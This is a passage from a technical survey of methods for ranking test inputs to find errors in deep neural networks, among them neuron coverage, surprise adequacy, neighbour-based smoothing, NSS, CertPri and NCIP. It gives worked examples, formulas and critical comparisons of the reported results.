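Activation coverage can also miss the rare combinations that Pei and colleagues had in mind. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron, so these two photographs cover both neurons even if no photograph of a clown activates them together. To account for combinations, Ma and colleagues also counted patterns, meaning the sets of most active neurons across all layers. These patterns are so numerous that the count soon stops being informative. Ma and colleagues found 4,999 different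 patterns for 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50, even when they recorded only the most active neuron in each layer. Because almost every photograph produced a new pattern, the count could not identify the unusual ones.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed a measure based on the distribution of activations across a whole layer instead of on each neuron separately. A later critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objects that this measure lacks two basic properties of coverage. Adding an input should never lower coverage, and the order of the inputs should not affect it.

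As for completeness, the survey reports only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness, meaning a network's ability to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input, so high coverage does not show that a network is safe to use. Adding coverage-increasing inputs to the training data did not necessarily make networks more robust either.

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, where an error is a wrong label. Testers can count activated neurons without labels, so they can also measure coverage in models that generate text, but they then need another definition of failure. The survey lists several definitions that researchers have used, including perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability, and the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong. The classifier results do not show whether coverage would help find these failures.

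## Can hidden values borrow labels from the training data?

Hidden neurons have no labels, but a tester can use labelled training examples to interpret their activations without working out what any single neuron means. The tester runs the examples through the network, records the hidden activations each one produces, and compares a new input's activations with these records. If the network predicts "cat" for a photograph whose activations are unlike those of the training images labelled "cat", the prediction is suspect.

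Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) turned this idea into a family of scores called surprise adequacy in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They objected that coverage counts the neurons whose activations pass some limit but ignores how far past it they go. Their scores treat the activations of many neurons as one vector (a list of numbers) and measure how unusual that vector is compared with those from the training data.

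Comparing whole vectors helps with two of the problems with single neurons. Reordering the neurons reorders every vector in the same way, so the distances between vectors stay the same. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is also less of a problem, because other activations in the vector can differ between the two.

For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compare an input only with the training examples that share its predicted label, since a photograph may be unusual for a cat without being unusual for the training set as a whole. This is called per-class fitting. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a network from the car maker Hyundai that labels every pixel of a road scene as lane, vehicle and so on. They had the same reason to separate the classes, and expected a comparison with pixels of all classes to be extremely noisy.

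### Three ways to measure surprise

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how common activations like the input's are among the training examples of the predicted class. The tester places a small bell curve K around each example's vector and averages the heights of these curves at the new input:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)), LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here a(x) is the input's activation vector and x₁ to xₙ are the training examples. The negative logarithm turns a low density into a high score, so a density of 0.1 gives an LSA of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

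Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides one distance by another. The first is from the input to the nearest training example with the same predicted label. The second is from that example to the nearest training example with any other label. DSA is therefore high when an input is far from its own class compared with the gap between classes.

Suppose the training data for the small network with hidden neurons A and B contains one cat, with hidden values (4, 2), and one horse, with hidden values (1, 6). The distance between these two points is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The network predicts "cat" for three new photographs, R, S and T.

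| Photograph | Hidden values | Distance to the cat | Distance to the horse | DSA, original | DSA, both distances from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, an ordinary cat | (5, 2) | 1 | 5.66 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| S, nearer the horse | (4, 5) | 3 | 3.16 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| T, on the far side of the cat | (7, 2) | 3 | 7.21 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The last column shows a different version of the formula, which measures the second distance from the new photograph instead of from the training cat. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) use this version on language models that classify code in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, and *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes DSA in the same way. Kim and colleagues wanted DSA to favour inputs near the boundary between classes, but their formula gives the same score to S, which lies towards the horse, and T, which does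 not. The later version gives them different scores, so the choice of formula can change a ranking. Different papers may therefore use different formulas for the results they report as "DSA".

Mahalanobis distance surprise adequacy (MDSA), from the Hyundai study, measures how far an input is from the average of its predicted class, allowing for how much the class normally varies:

MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

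μ is the average activation vector of the class, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. If the neurons vary independently, the formula divides each neuron's distance from its average by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Asgari and colleagues leave out the square root, which does not affect the ranking.

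A single average can describe a class badly. If the training cats form two groups, such as close-ups of faces and whole animals, the average may fall between them, where there are no cats. Weiss and Tonella describe variants that first divide the training examples into clusters and fit a separate score to each.

In Kim and colleagues' original tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network was less accurate on the more surprising test images. In the Hyundai study, engineers could cut labelling costs by up to half by not labelling unsurprising images, and still estimate the network's performance with little error.

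### Do the scores survive a change of scale?

DSA fails the rescaling test. If we multiply neuron A's values by 10 as before, the training cat moves to (40, 2), the horse to (10, 6), R to (50, 2) and S to (40, 5). R is now 10 away from the training cat, while S is still 3 away. The training cat and the horse are 30.3 apart, so DSA is 0.33 for R and 0.10 for S. R, the ordinary cat, now ranks as riskier than S. The order also reverses in the version of DSA that measures both distances from the photograph.

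MDSA passes the rescaling test if the tester recalculates the average and the covariance afterwards. Suppose the activations for the training cats average (4, 2), and each neuron varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. MDSA is 1 for R and 3 for S. After the rescaling, R is 10 from the average along neuron A, but the standard deviation of A is now also 10, so the score is still 1. The same cancellation happens when neurons vary together.

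Rescaling a neuron can also leave LSA's ranking unchanged. If the width of the bell curves follows the covariance of the training activations, it adds the same constant to every input's score. However, Kim and colleagues also dropped neurons whose variance was below a fixed threshold, usually 0.00001, and rescaling can push a neuron's variance below that threshold.

However, MDSA still gives weight to neurons that have no effect on the output, and DSA can be useful in practice even though it fails the test. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on unaltered test images, and DSA ranked errors better than per-class MDSA for 13 of 15 image classifiers. This may be because training does not choose the scale of the last hidden layer at random.

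### Why distances suit the last hidden layer

Researchers have found that classifiers become strikingly regular if training continues after the network gets almost every training example right. They call this neural collapse. Let h(x) be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, μ_c the average of h(x) over the training examples of class c, μ the average of all the class averages, and w_c the weights that lead to the score for label c. Liu and colleagues summarise neural collapse in four parts:

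- Examples of a class bunch together: h(x) ≈ μ_c for each training example x in class c.
- The classes spread out evenly: the vectors μ_c − μ have equal lengths and equal angles between them. With three classes, the angle is 120 degrees.
- The final weights line up with the classes: w_c ≈ s(μ_c − μ), with the same constant s for every label.
- The network picks the nearest class: its prediction is the label c with the smallest distance ‖h(x) − μ_c‖.

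The last part follows from the two before it. The squared distance to a class average is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(h − μ)·(μ_c − μ) + ‖μ_c − μ‖²

The first term is the same for every label. The last term is too, because the lengths are equal. The nearest class is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. Since the final weights point in the same direction as μ_c − μ, this class also has the highest score, provided the constants in the final layer do not favour any label.

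In such a network, the distance to the training cats measures support for "cat", although no neuron stands for "cat". The neurons' scale is also no longer arbitrary. Multiplying one neuron by 10 would stretch the class averages and shrink the weights along that neuron's direction, so the two would no longer line up. Euclidean distance may therefore work reasonably well on a collapsed network, even though it fails the rescaling test.

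But the more complete the collapse, the less a comparison between classes can add to the output. By the equation above, the difference between an input's squared distances to "cat" and "horse" is then proportional to the difference between the two label scores, which the tester already has. Only an input's distance from all the classes would be new information. MDSA also needs the inverse of a class's covariance matrix, which wouldn't exist for a class with no remaining spread because the matrix would be all zeros.

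Real networks collapse only partly, and the pattern describes their activations on training examples. A test input can still fall between the classes or far from all of them.

Neural collapse, as Liu and colleagues describe it, also concerns only the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, images of two cats in different poses or against different backgrounds may produce very different activations, because the network has not yet grouped the images by class. A nearby training example is therefore weaker evidence for a label in these layers.

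Kim and colleagues tested how the choice of layer affects how well the scores distinguish adversarial images from unaltered ones. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC of DSA rose from 79% in the first layer to 95% in the last hidden layer. For another, it peaked at 83% in an early layer and fell to 70% in the last. LSA did not clearly work better in deep layers. These figures measure how well the scores detect altered images, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary errors.

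### Taking labels and predictions from neighbours

A tester can check whether the nearest training examples have the label the network predicted, instead of measuring how far away they are. Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018) does this with the training examples closest to an input in the network's hidden layers. If the network predicts "cat" but most of the neighbours are horses, the prediction gets little support. Bao and colleagues describe the result as an indirect estimate of confidence. DATIS, a related method presented at the software testing conference ISSTA in 2024, bases its uncertainty scores on an input's distances to the nearest training examples.

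Bao and colleagues' own method, nearest neighbour smoothing, needs no training data. It takes its neighbours from the other unlabelled test inputs. For each input, it finds the ten nearest neighbours in a hidden layer, averages the probabilities that the network gives them, and mixes this average with the input's own probabilities:

p = α × p(input) + (1 − α) × p(neighbours)

They usually set α to 0.5, which weights both parts equally. Finally, they apply an ordinary output-based score, such as DeepGini, to the mixture.

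One of their CIFAR-10 examples shows how smoothing can expose a high-confidence error. The network classified a horse as a bird with 99% probability, so its DeepGini score was only about 0.02. The five neighbours shown with it were also horses, all classified correctly with at least 99% probability. An equal mixture gives "bird" and "horse" about 0.5 each, which raises DeepGini to about 0.5. Smoothing also helps with correct predictions that have low confidence. The network gave the correct label for an aeroplane only 32% probability, but the neighbours were aeroplanes classified correctly with at least 96% probability, so smoothing moves the image down the ranking.

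*TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) predicts a network's errors using labelled inputs for which the tester already knows whether the network was right or wrong, about 8,000 of them for CIFAR-10. A separate network, trained on images without labels, converts every image into a vector of features, and the method links each image to its 100 nearest neighbours. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, then learns to recognise inputs whose neighbours the tested network tends to get wrong. A small classifier combines the graph network's output with the tested network's label scores to estimate the probability of an error.

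Here the neighbours supply the label "right" or "wrong" instead of "cat" or "horse". Once the tester has labelled a few errors in a group of confident ones, these labels can reveal the rest. On one CIFAR-10 network, ranking by neighbours alone found 51% of the errors that a perfect ranking would have found, averaged over a range of small labelling budgets, compared with 30% for random choice. The combined method beat DeepGini on all three CIFAR-10 networks, by 9%, 20% and 14%.

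Part of this advantage may depend on how Li and colleagues built their networks. They trained two of the three with uneven numbers of examples per class. In one of these two, many errors fell into two classes with too little training data, and such errors are easy to find from their neighbours. DeepGini also worked without the 8,000 labels.

Bao and colleagues later compared all these methods on unaltered images. The table shows APFD as a percentage, averaged over three networks for each dataset. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains house numbers, and STL-10 contains animals and vehicles. Both smoothing columns use DeepGini. The first uses neighbours from the tested network's hidden layer, and the second uses neighbours from a separately trained network.

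| Dataset | DSA | DeepGini | Smoothing, own layer | Smoothing, separate network | TestRank | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 98.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.3 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| SVHN | 83.0 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| STL-10 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 78.7 |

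DSA did worse than DeepGini on every dataset, but smoothing with the tested network's own hidden layer did better. Smoothing uses the hidden layer only to find similar inputs and takes its evidence about labels from output probabilities. This seems to be a better use of hidden activations than treating distance as a sign of error.

However, the largest gains, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, came from using a separate network. The tested networks classified only 54% to 70% of the images in these two datasets correctly, so their hidden layers may have been poor guides to which images were similar. Li and colleagues also found that replacing TestRank's separate features with those of the tested network lowered its results by about 6% on average. Much of the benefit of neighbours therefore comes from a better representation of the images rather than from the tested network's activations.

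### The cost of storing and comparing activations

To calculate DSA, a tester must store the activation vectors of the training examples and compare each new input with all of them. With 1,600 activations for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images, one copy takes about 0.4 gigabytes. Processing many inputs at once is faster but multiplies the memory needed. Weiss and Tonella calculate that eight parallel processes, each handling 32 inputs, could need more than 98 gigabytes. They report that DSA still performs acceptably when the tester reduces the load by keeping only a sample of the training examples.

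These computing requirements limit which layers a tester can use. Byun and colleagues measured DSA only in the last one or two layers because earlier ones produced vectors too long for their hardware, even though they thought middle layers might work better.

LSA also compares each input with every training example in the class, and its calculations can crash when there are many neurons. Weiss and Tonella prevented most crashes by keeping only the neurons that vary most and adding a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. MDSA takes less computation because it summarises each class once, as an average and a covariance matrix, and then no longer needs the individual examples. But the number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons needs almost 17 million entries per class.

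Ranking 31,200 CIFAR-10 images took Bao and colleagues 1,929 seconds with DSA, 216 with per-class MDSA, 642 with TestRank and 27 with nearest neighbour smoothing. Even DSA's half hour of computing is much less work than labelling thousands of images. Access to the training data can be a bigger obstacle, since a tester outside the company that built the network may not have it.

### Errors that look ordinary

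All the surprise scores share a weakness that better hardware cannot fix. *ActGraph* (2022), which proposes a competing method, argues that the scores are less effective on ordinary errors because the network makes these errors by confusing the input's hidden features with those of the wrong class.

Suppose a photograph of a horse produces the hidden values (4.2, 2) in the small network. The network predicts "cat", and the nearest training cat is 0.2 away, so DSA is 0.2/5 = 0.04. R, a correctly classified cat, scored 0.20, so the misclassified horse ranks behind it. Neural collapse makes this more likely, because a collapsed network predicts the class whose average is nearest. An input close to the wrong class's average gets both a wrong label and a low surprise score.

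Kim and colleagues group the training examples by the label the network predicts rather than the label a person gave, which can also hide some errors. If the network also mistakes a similar horse in the training data for a cat, that horse joins the "cat" group and makes the new photograph look even more typical. Grouping by human labels would avoid this, but would not help when real cats are just as close to the photograph.

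The experiments in *ActGraph* fit this explanation. They scored each ranking of the first 100 inputs by how close it came to a perfect ranking, which would score 1. On unaltered images, DSA averaged 0.36 over four networks and DeepGini averaged 0.65. On images from an attack that makes networks give wrong answers with high confidence, DSA scored 0.76 and DeepGini 0.63. Over the whole ranking, though, DeepGini was ahead even on the attacked images. DSA may also have been at a disadvantage, because its results changed with the size of a set of at most 2,000 inputs, which suggests that it had far fewer examples to compare with than the full training set contains.

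Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern with adversarial images, where a surprise score gave the best ranking in 10 of 15 cases. They suggest that surprise mainly detects inputs that differ from the training data. A network can still classify such inputs correctly, as it might with an unusual cat. Some also aren't worth testing. Kim and colleagues point out that a traffic sign would get a very high surprise score from an animal classifier but be irrelevant to its task.

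Even images altered to fool the network can look ordinary in the last hidden layer. When Kim and colleagues used LSA in that layer to detect one attack on MNIST, the AUROC was only 38%, because the attacked images scored as less surprising than the unaltered ones. In the first layer, the AUROC for the same attack was 99%. A tester could therefore use earlier layers to catch altered images, but an ordinary photograph of a horse that looks like a cat contains no alteration to detect.

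## Can inputs be ranked by how much the activations move?

Neuron sensitivity is how much a neuron's activation changes when the input changes slightly. A tester can measure it without labels or training data by comparing the neuron's activation on the original input with its activation on an altered copy. Huang and colleagues based a ranking method on this idea, called neuron sensitivity-guided test case selection (NSS).

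*Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, the 2024 journal version of a paper by Huang, Bu and colleagues, reports that DeepGini's formula did worse than random selection when applied to hidden activations. Of the 5% of MNIST images that the formula selected for the network LeNet-1, 18.6% were faults, compared with 21.3% for random selection. For LeNet-5, the figures were 15.0% and 18.8%.

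### How NSS works

The method has four steps:

1. Take a random 10% of the unlabelled inputs and make a mildly altered copy of each, for example by rotating or brightening the image.
2. Run both versions through the network. For each hidden neuron, add up the absolute changes in its activation over the whole sample, and keep the 10% of neurons with the largest totals.
3. Make one altered copy x′ of every input x in the full set, and add up the absolute changes in the neurons kept: score(x) = Σᵢ |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x′)|, where Nᵢ is the activation of neuron i.
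4. Rank the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.

The 2023 version of the paper illustrates the last two steps with four inputs and two neurons.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Change | Neuron 2 | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

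The order is 3, 1, 4, 2. Input 4 produces the highest activation in the table, but only the changes count.

NSS thus measures how stable a neuron is instead of interpreting what it means. Huang and colleagues interpret a large change as a sign that the network has not learned enough about an input. They take the lack of change for input 2 as a sign that the network has learned enough about it, and add that training on this input would not change the network's weights.

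That holds only if the network classifies input 2 correctly. A network may mistake a photograph of a horse for a cat and react in the same way when the photograph is slightly brighter. Its activations would hardly change, so NSS would rank the photograph near the end, even though training on it with the correct label would change the weights considerably.

NSS also takes the absolute value of each change, so the score doesn't show whether an activation rose or fell. In the small network from the first section, raising neuron A's activation from 2 to 3 makes "cat" more likely and lowering it from 2 to 1 makes "cat" less likely, but both changes add 1 to the score.

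### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested NSS on four image datasets with two networks each. They altered every test image in one of seven ways (shift, rotation, scaling, shear, contrast, brightness or blur) and kept its original label. They stopped training the networks early so that there would be enough errors to find. For example, their LeNet-5 classified 91.8% of the original MNIST images correctly, whereas a fully trained one in Liu and colleagues' experiments reached 99.2%.

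The table gives the percentage of faults among the first 5% of images selected. The method PRIMA looks for changes in the prediction.

| Dataset and network | NSS | DeepGini | Maximum probability | PRIMA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 81.8 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 | 21.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 81.8 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 18.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 70.2 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 50.3 | 31.2 |
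| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 89.4 | 55.0 | 70.3 | 54.8 | 26.3 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 60.1 | 28.8 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 77.3 | 53.0 | 59.7 | 51.9 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 71.4 | 50.4 | 60.8 | 48.3 | 28.8 |

NSS averages 74%, compared with 60% for maximum probability and 56% for DeepGini, but all three competitors outperform it on SVHN with LeNet-5. Its lead shrinks with larger budgets. When the tester labels 20% of the SVHN images for VGG-16, maximum probability finds 52.1% faults and NSS finds 43.3%. The figures for NSS and DeepGini are the same in both versions of the paper, and the later version adds the comparisons with maximum probability and PRIMA.

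NSS also found new types of error faster than every competitor on all eight pairs, though on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20 it was barely ahead of random choice. DeepGini did worse than random choice on two pairs.

Huang and colleagues retrained the networks with the selected images added, and the images chosen by NSS usually helped most. With 5% of the MNIST images, LeNet-1 improved by 9.0 percentage points using NSS, 7.5 using DeepGini and 7.1 using random choice. Most of the NSS gain probably came from the extra training, because these networks had not finished training.

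Some figures raise doubts about the comparison. DeepGini and maximum probability usually give almost identical rankings, as Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, yet here they differ by 15 points on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20. The journal version reports an APFD of 99.2% for NSS on MNIST with LeNet-1, but if 21.3% of the images are faults, even a perfect order would score only 89.4%. The fault detection rates do not have this problem, so they are better evidence.

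### Most of the gain does not need a hidden layer

The choice of layer makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, NSS reached a fault detection rate of 30.25% at a 20% budget with the earliest layer tested, hardly better than the 28.9% for random choice. The rate rose to 54.85% with the last layer of the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Huang and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to local details, whereas later ones contain information about the whole image.

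They also measured movement in the final layer, whose values DeepGini uses. The table compares average fault detection rates over the eight pairs at a 20% budget.

| Score | Average fault detection rate |
|---|---|
| DeepGini, no altered copy | 39.8% |
| Maximum probability, no altered copy | 44.6% |
| Movement in the final layer | 51.8% |
| Movement in the last encoder layer | 56.8% |

Ranking by movement in the final layer scores 12 points higher than DeepGini, and using the hidden layer instead adds another 5. Most of the advantage over DeepGini therefore comes from comparing the image with an altered copy, which a tester can do without seeing any hidden activations. The hidden layer did better on seven of the eight pairs, but the final layer scored 8 points higher on SVHN with VGG-16. The comparison may also be unfair to the final layer. Huang and colleagues used the most sensitive 20%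 of the neurons in each hidden layer, and if they did the same in the final layer, the score included only two of its ten values.

Using only the most sensitive neurons mainly saves time. With a 20% budget on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, the most sensitive 1% of neurons gave a fault detection rate of 52.9%, the top 10% gave 54.1% and all of them gave 55.1%. The differences were larger on MNIST with LeNet-1, where the rates were 48.9%, 53.3% and 59.3%, but finding the sensitive neurons and scoring the images took 42 seconds, compared with 383 seconds with every neuron. NSS is slower than DeepGini, which needs only one pass through the network for each image.

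### Does movement predict ordinary errors?

To support the 2023 paper's main assumption, Huang and colleagues trained each network to two levels of accuracy and found that the less accurate version was more sensitive. A comparison between networks is of little help to a tester, who has one network and needs to know which inputs it gets wrong.

The journal version fills this gap by sorting each network's images by their NSS score, dividing them into ten groups and measuring the accuracy of each group. Accuracy falls as the score rises, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −1. These correlations describe averages over large groups, so they overstate how well the score ranks single images. For LeNet-1 on MNIST, the correlation is −1, but the top fifth of the ranking contains only half of the faults.

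A more serious concern is that the score uses the same seven alterations that produced the test images. These alterations raised the average share of images that the eight networks misclassified from about 14% to about 25%, so many of the faults must be images on which a rotation or a blur changed the network's answer. A score that applies another rotation or blur and measures the reaction is well suited to finding these faults, but it may be less good at finding an unaltered image of a horse that looks like a cat. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs may differ from their simulated ones, and call for experiments on real data.

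Results for a related method, EffiMAP, suggest caution. EffiMAP alters both the input and the network, and ranks inputs by how much the prediction changes. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten networks with unaltered images, measuring the area under the fault-finding curve as a share of the area for a perfect order. EffiMAP averaged 0.86, below DeepGini's 0.92. Liu and colleagues did not test NSS, which might have done better.

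Huang and colleagues tested single alterations, but their results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret. The 2023 paper describes each row of its table as a set of test images that all have the same alteration. On blurred images, 81.4% of the images NSS selected at a 5% budget were faults, but so were 66.3% of a random selection. On shifted images, the figures were 52.0% for NSS and 14.8% for random selection. The journal version presents the same NSS figures as the results of using different alterations to compute the score, and concludes that blur works best for this network. The two descriptions cannot both be right. If the first is correct, blur stands out only because it caused faults in most of the images.

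The choice of alteration seems to matter. For VGG-16, the journal version gives fault detection rates from 62.5% with brightness to 79.0% with shifts. Huang and colleagues mix all seven alterations because a tester without labels cannot tell in advance which will work best. But mixing adds noise, since a strong blur may move one image's activations more than a slight contrast change moves another's, whether or not the network classifies either image correctly.

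### A neuron's scale still affects the ranking

In the four-input example, no rescaling can change the order, because neither neuron changes more for a lower-ranked input than for a higher-ranked one. The journal version adds a third neuron, which changes by 0.2 for input 1 and not at all for input 3. Input 1 now scores 0.4 and ranks ahead of input 3, which still scores 0.3.

If we triple neuron 2's activations and divide its outgoing weights by three, the network's predictions stay the same, but input 1 now scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 and input 3 scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.7. This reverses their order, so NSS fails the rescaling test. Scale also affects which neurons are chosen, since multiplying a neuron's activations by a large enough constant will put it among the most sensitive 10%.

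Dividing each neuron's change by its average change over the sample would fix this, but neurons with no effect on the output would still count. NSS does not account for the later weights, whereas movement in the final layer already reflects them.

### Would NSS find confident errors?

Huang and colleagues argue that NSS beats DeepGini because it also finds errors the network makes with high confidence, but neither version of their paper reports how confident the network was in the errors that NSS found.

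The NSS experiments did not include backdoored inputs, and the method could succeed or fail on them. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to answer "cat" whenever a small yellow square appears in the corner. Rotating or shifting the image may move the square to a place where the network no longer responds to it. The activations would then change sharply, and NSS would rank the image early. Slightly brightening the image may leave the square just as effective, in which case the network would respond to both copies in the same way and the image would look safe.

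### Measuring movement in the output

Four other methods also look for instability, but none of them has to read hidden activations.

| Method | What changes | What the method measures | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | The input | Hidden activations | Access to a hidden layer |
| PRIMA | The input and the network | Predictions | Access to the weights, labelled examples |
| CertPri | The input | How steeply the top probability changes | Gradients, or estimates of them |
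| TDPR | The stage of training | The network's behaviour on the input | Saved copies of the network, labelled examples |
| NCIP | The stage of training | Output probabilities | Saved copies of the network |

PRIMA makes altered copies of the input and many slightly modified copies of the network. An input is suspicious if many of these copies change the prediction. A ranking model trained on labeled examples combines the signals into one score.

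Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *CertPri*, report that PRIMA improves on output-based scores by about 10% on average but takes more than 100 times as long. For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, they measured 1,650 seconds per 1,000 images, including the time to train the ranking model, compared with 7 seconds for DeepGini. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, PRIMA found slightly fewer faults than DeepGini on average at a 5% budget (55.6% versus 56.2%), despite the extra computation.

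PRIMA does much worse if the tester cannot modify the network, because it can then use only altered inputs. On images, Zheng and colleagues found that its score, again as a share of a perfect ordering's score, fell from 0.74 to 0.59. DeepGini, which needs only the network's output, scored 0.80 in the same tests.

CertPri ranks an input by how much it would have to change for the network to become more confident in its prediction. Zheng and colleagues call this the movement cost in feature space, and the target a "class center". But the target is an output probability, unlike the class averages that surprise scores use. If the predicted label has probability p,

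target = min(p × (1 + log(1 + p)), 1)

For a probability of 0.5, the target is about 0.70. The method then estimates L, the fastest rate at which the gap between the probability and the target can change near the input. The input has to move at least this far to reach the target:

minimum cost = (target − p) / L

With a gap of 0.2, the minimum movement cost is 0.1 if L is 2 and 0.4 if L is 0.5. CertPri ranks the inputs with the lowest costs first, on the theory that a wrong prediction is easier to push towards higher confidence than a right one. Zheng and colleagues checked this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into ten groups by the network's confidence. Wrong and right predictions had significantly different movement costs, which suggests that the cost contains information that the probability alone does not.

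To estimate L, CertPri calculates gradients at 60 random points near the input and fits a statistical distribution to the largest values. The paper calls the method "certifiable" because there is a mathematical proof for its formula for the minimum distance to a higher probability. But the proof requires the true value of L, which CertPri only estimates. The guarantee also covers only this distance, so it does not show whether the prediction is right.

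Zheng and colleagues tested CertPri on 50 combinations of data and model, including text, speech and tables. On classification it averaged 0.90, compared with 0.77 for PRIMA and 0.73 for DeepGini. But over half of the classification tests contained images that an attacker had altered, which increased CertPri's lead. The gap was largest on attacks designed to fool surprise scores, output-based scores and PRIMA, but not CertPri. On these, CertPri scored 0.88 and DeepGini 0.54. On graph data and speech, where the inputs had not been attacked, DeepGini was slightly ahead until they widened the area from which CertPri takes its random points.

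CertPri took 29 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-50, about four times as long as DeepGini. It can estimate the gradients from outputs alone, which lowered its score on images only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87.

### Movement during training

A tester can also leave the input unchanged and compare copies of the network saved at different points in training, called checkpoints. An image that the network classifies as a cat at one checkpoint and a dog at another may be close to the boundary between the two labels.

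*Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents TDPR, which records how the network's behaviour on each test input changes during training. A ranking model then learns which patterns of change are typical of errors. The output probabilities at each checkpoint are enough to record these changes, so TDPR does not depend on hidden activations. In the paper's experiments, TDPR beat seven other methods on eight combinations of data and network.

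Liu and colleagues got mixed results with TDPR. On unaltered inputs it averaged 0.87 over 14 networks, below DeepGini's 0.88. On images altered by attackers it was the best method, with 0.95 against 0.90. Training the ranking model took over two hours for ResNet-152, a large network that sorts photographs into 200 classes, but ranking the images afterwards took 15 seconds.

Their own method, NCIP, needs no ranking model and no labels. It first selects 30 checkpoints, leaving out the first tenth of training. For each candidate, it measures how evenly the final layer's weights for the different labels are spread out, a sign of neural collapse. Starting with the finished network, it repeatedly adds the checkpoint whose measurement differs most from those already chosen, so that the set covers a range of training stages.

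For each input, NCIP then compares the output probabilities at each checkpoint, q, with those of the finished network, p:

distance = ½ Σᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

If the finished network gives cat, dog and horse the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and an earlier checkpoint gave (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. This is the amount of probability that moved from one label to another, and unlike the movement of a hidden neuron, it stays the same when the neuron is rescaled. NCIP averages the distances over the checkpoints, puts the average on a common scale with 1 minus the margin, and adds the two.

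NCIP averaged 0.91 over the 14 networks, compared with 0.88 for DeepGini. The improvement was small on most image datasets. On CIFAR-10, NCIP scored 0.952 with ResNet-18, compared with 0.942 for DeepGini, but it scored slightly lower than DeepGini with VGG-11. The largest gain was on film reviews, where NCIP scored 0.844 and DeepGini 0.725 with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

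Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. Changes in probability alone averaged 0.885, almost the same as DeepGini. Adding the margin raised this to 0.888, adding the selection of checkpoints raised it to 0.903, and the full method reached 0.909. Instability during training is about as informative by itself as the final output, and the results depend heavily on which checkpoints the tester compares. On a dataset with 100 classes, changes in probability alone revealed 260 types of error in the first 5% of images, compared with 360 for DeepGini and 374 for the full method.

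NCIP is slower than output-based scores because it runs 30 copies of the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it took 20 seconds to choose the checkpoints and 34 seconds to rank the images, while output-based scores took about 7 seconds. For ResNet-152, the ranking took 374 seconds, compared with 19 for output-based scores. The greater obstacle is that a company that buys a finished network will rarely get the checkpoints. For language models, Liu and colleagues used only checkpoints from fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. They counted a generated text as a failure if it shared few words and word pairs with a reference text. Of the methods tested, NCIP ranked these failures best for one small model, OPT-125m, and came close to the best for another, GPT-2.

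Comparing checkpoints does not help find errors that the network learns early and never corrects. If the network has classified a certain kind of horse as a cat, with high probability, since the first few rounds of training, then a photograph of such a horse has a small distance between checkpoints and a large margin. NCIP therefore ranks the photograph near the end, even though the network misclassifies it.

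## Can a neuron be tied to the label it supports?

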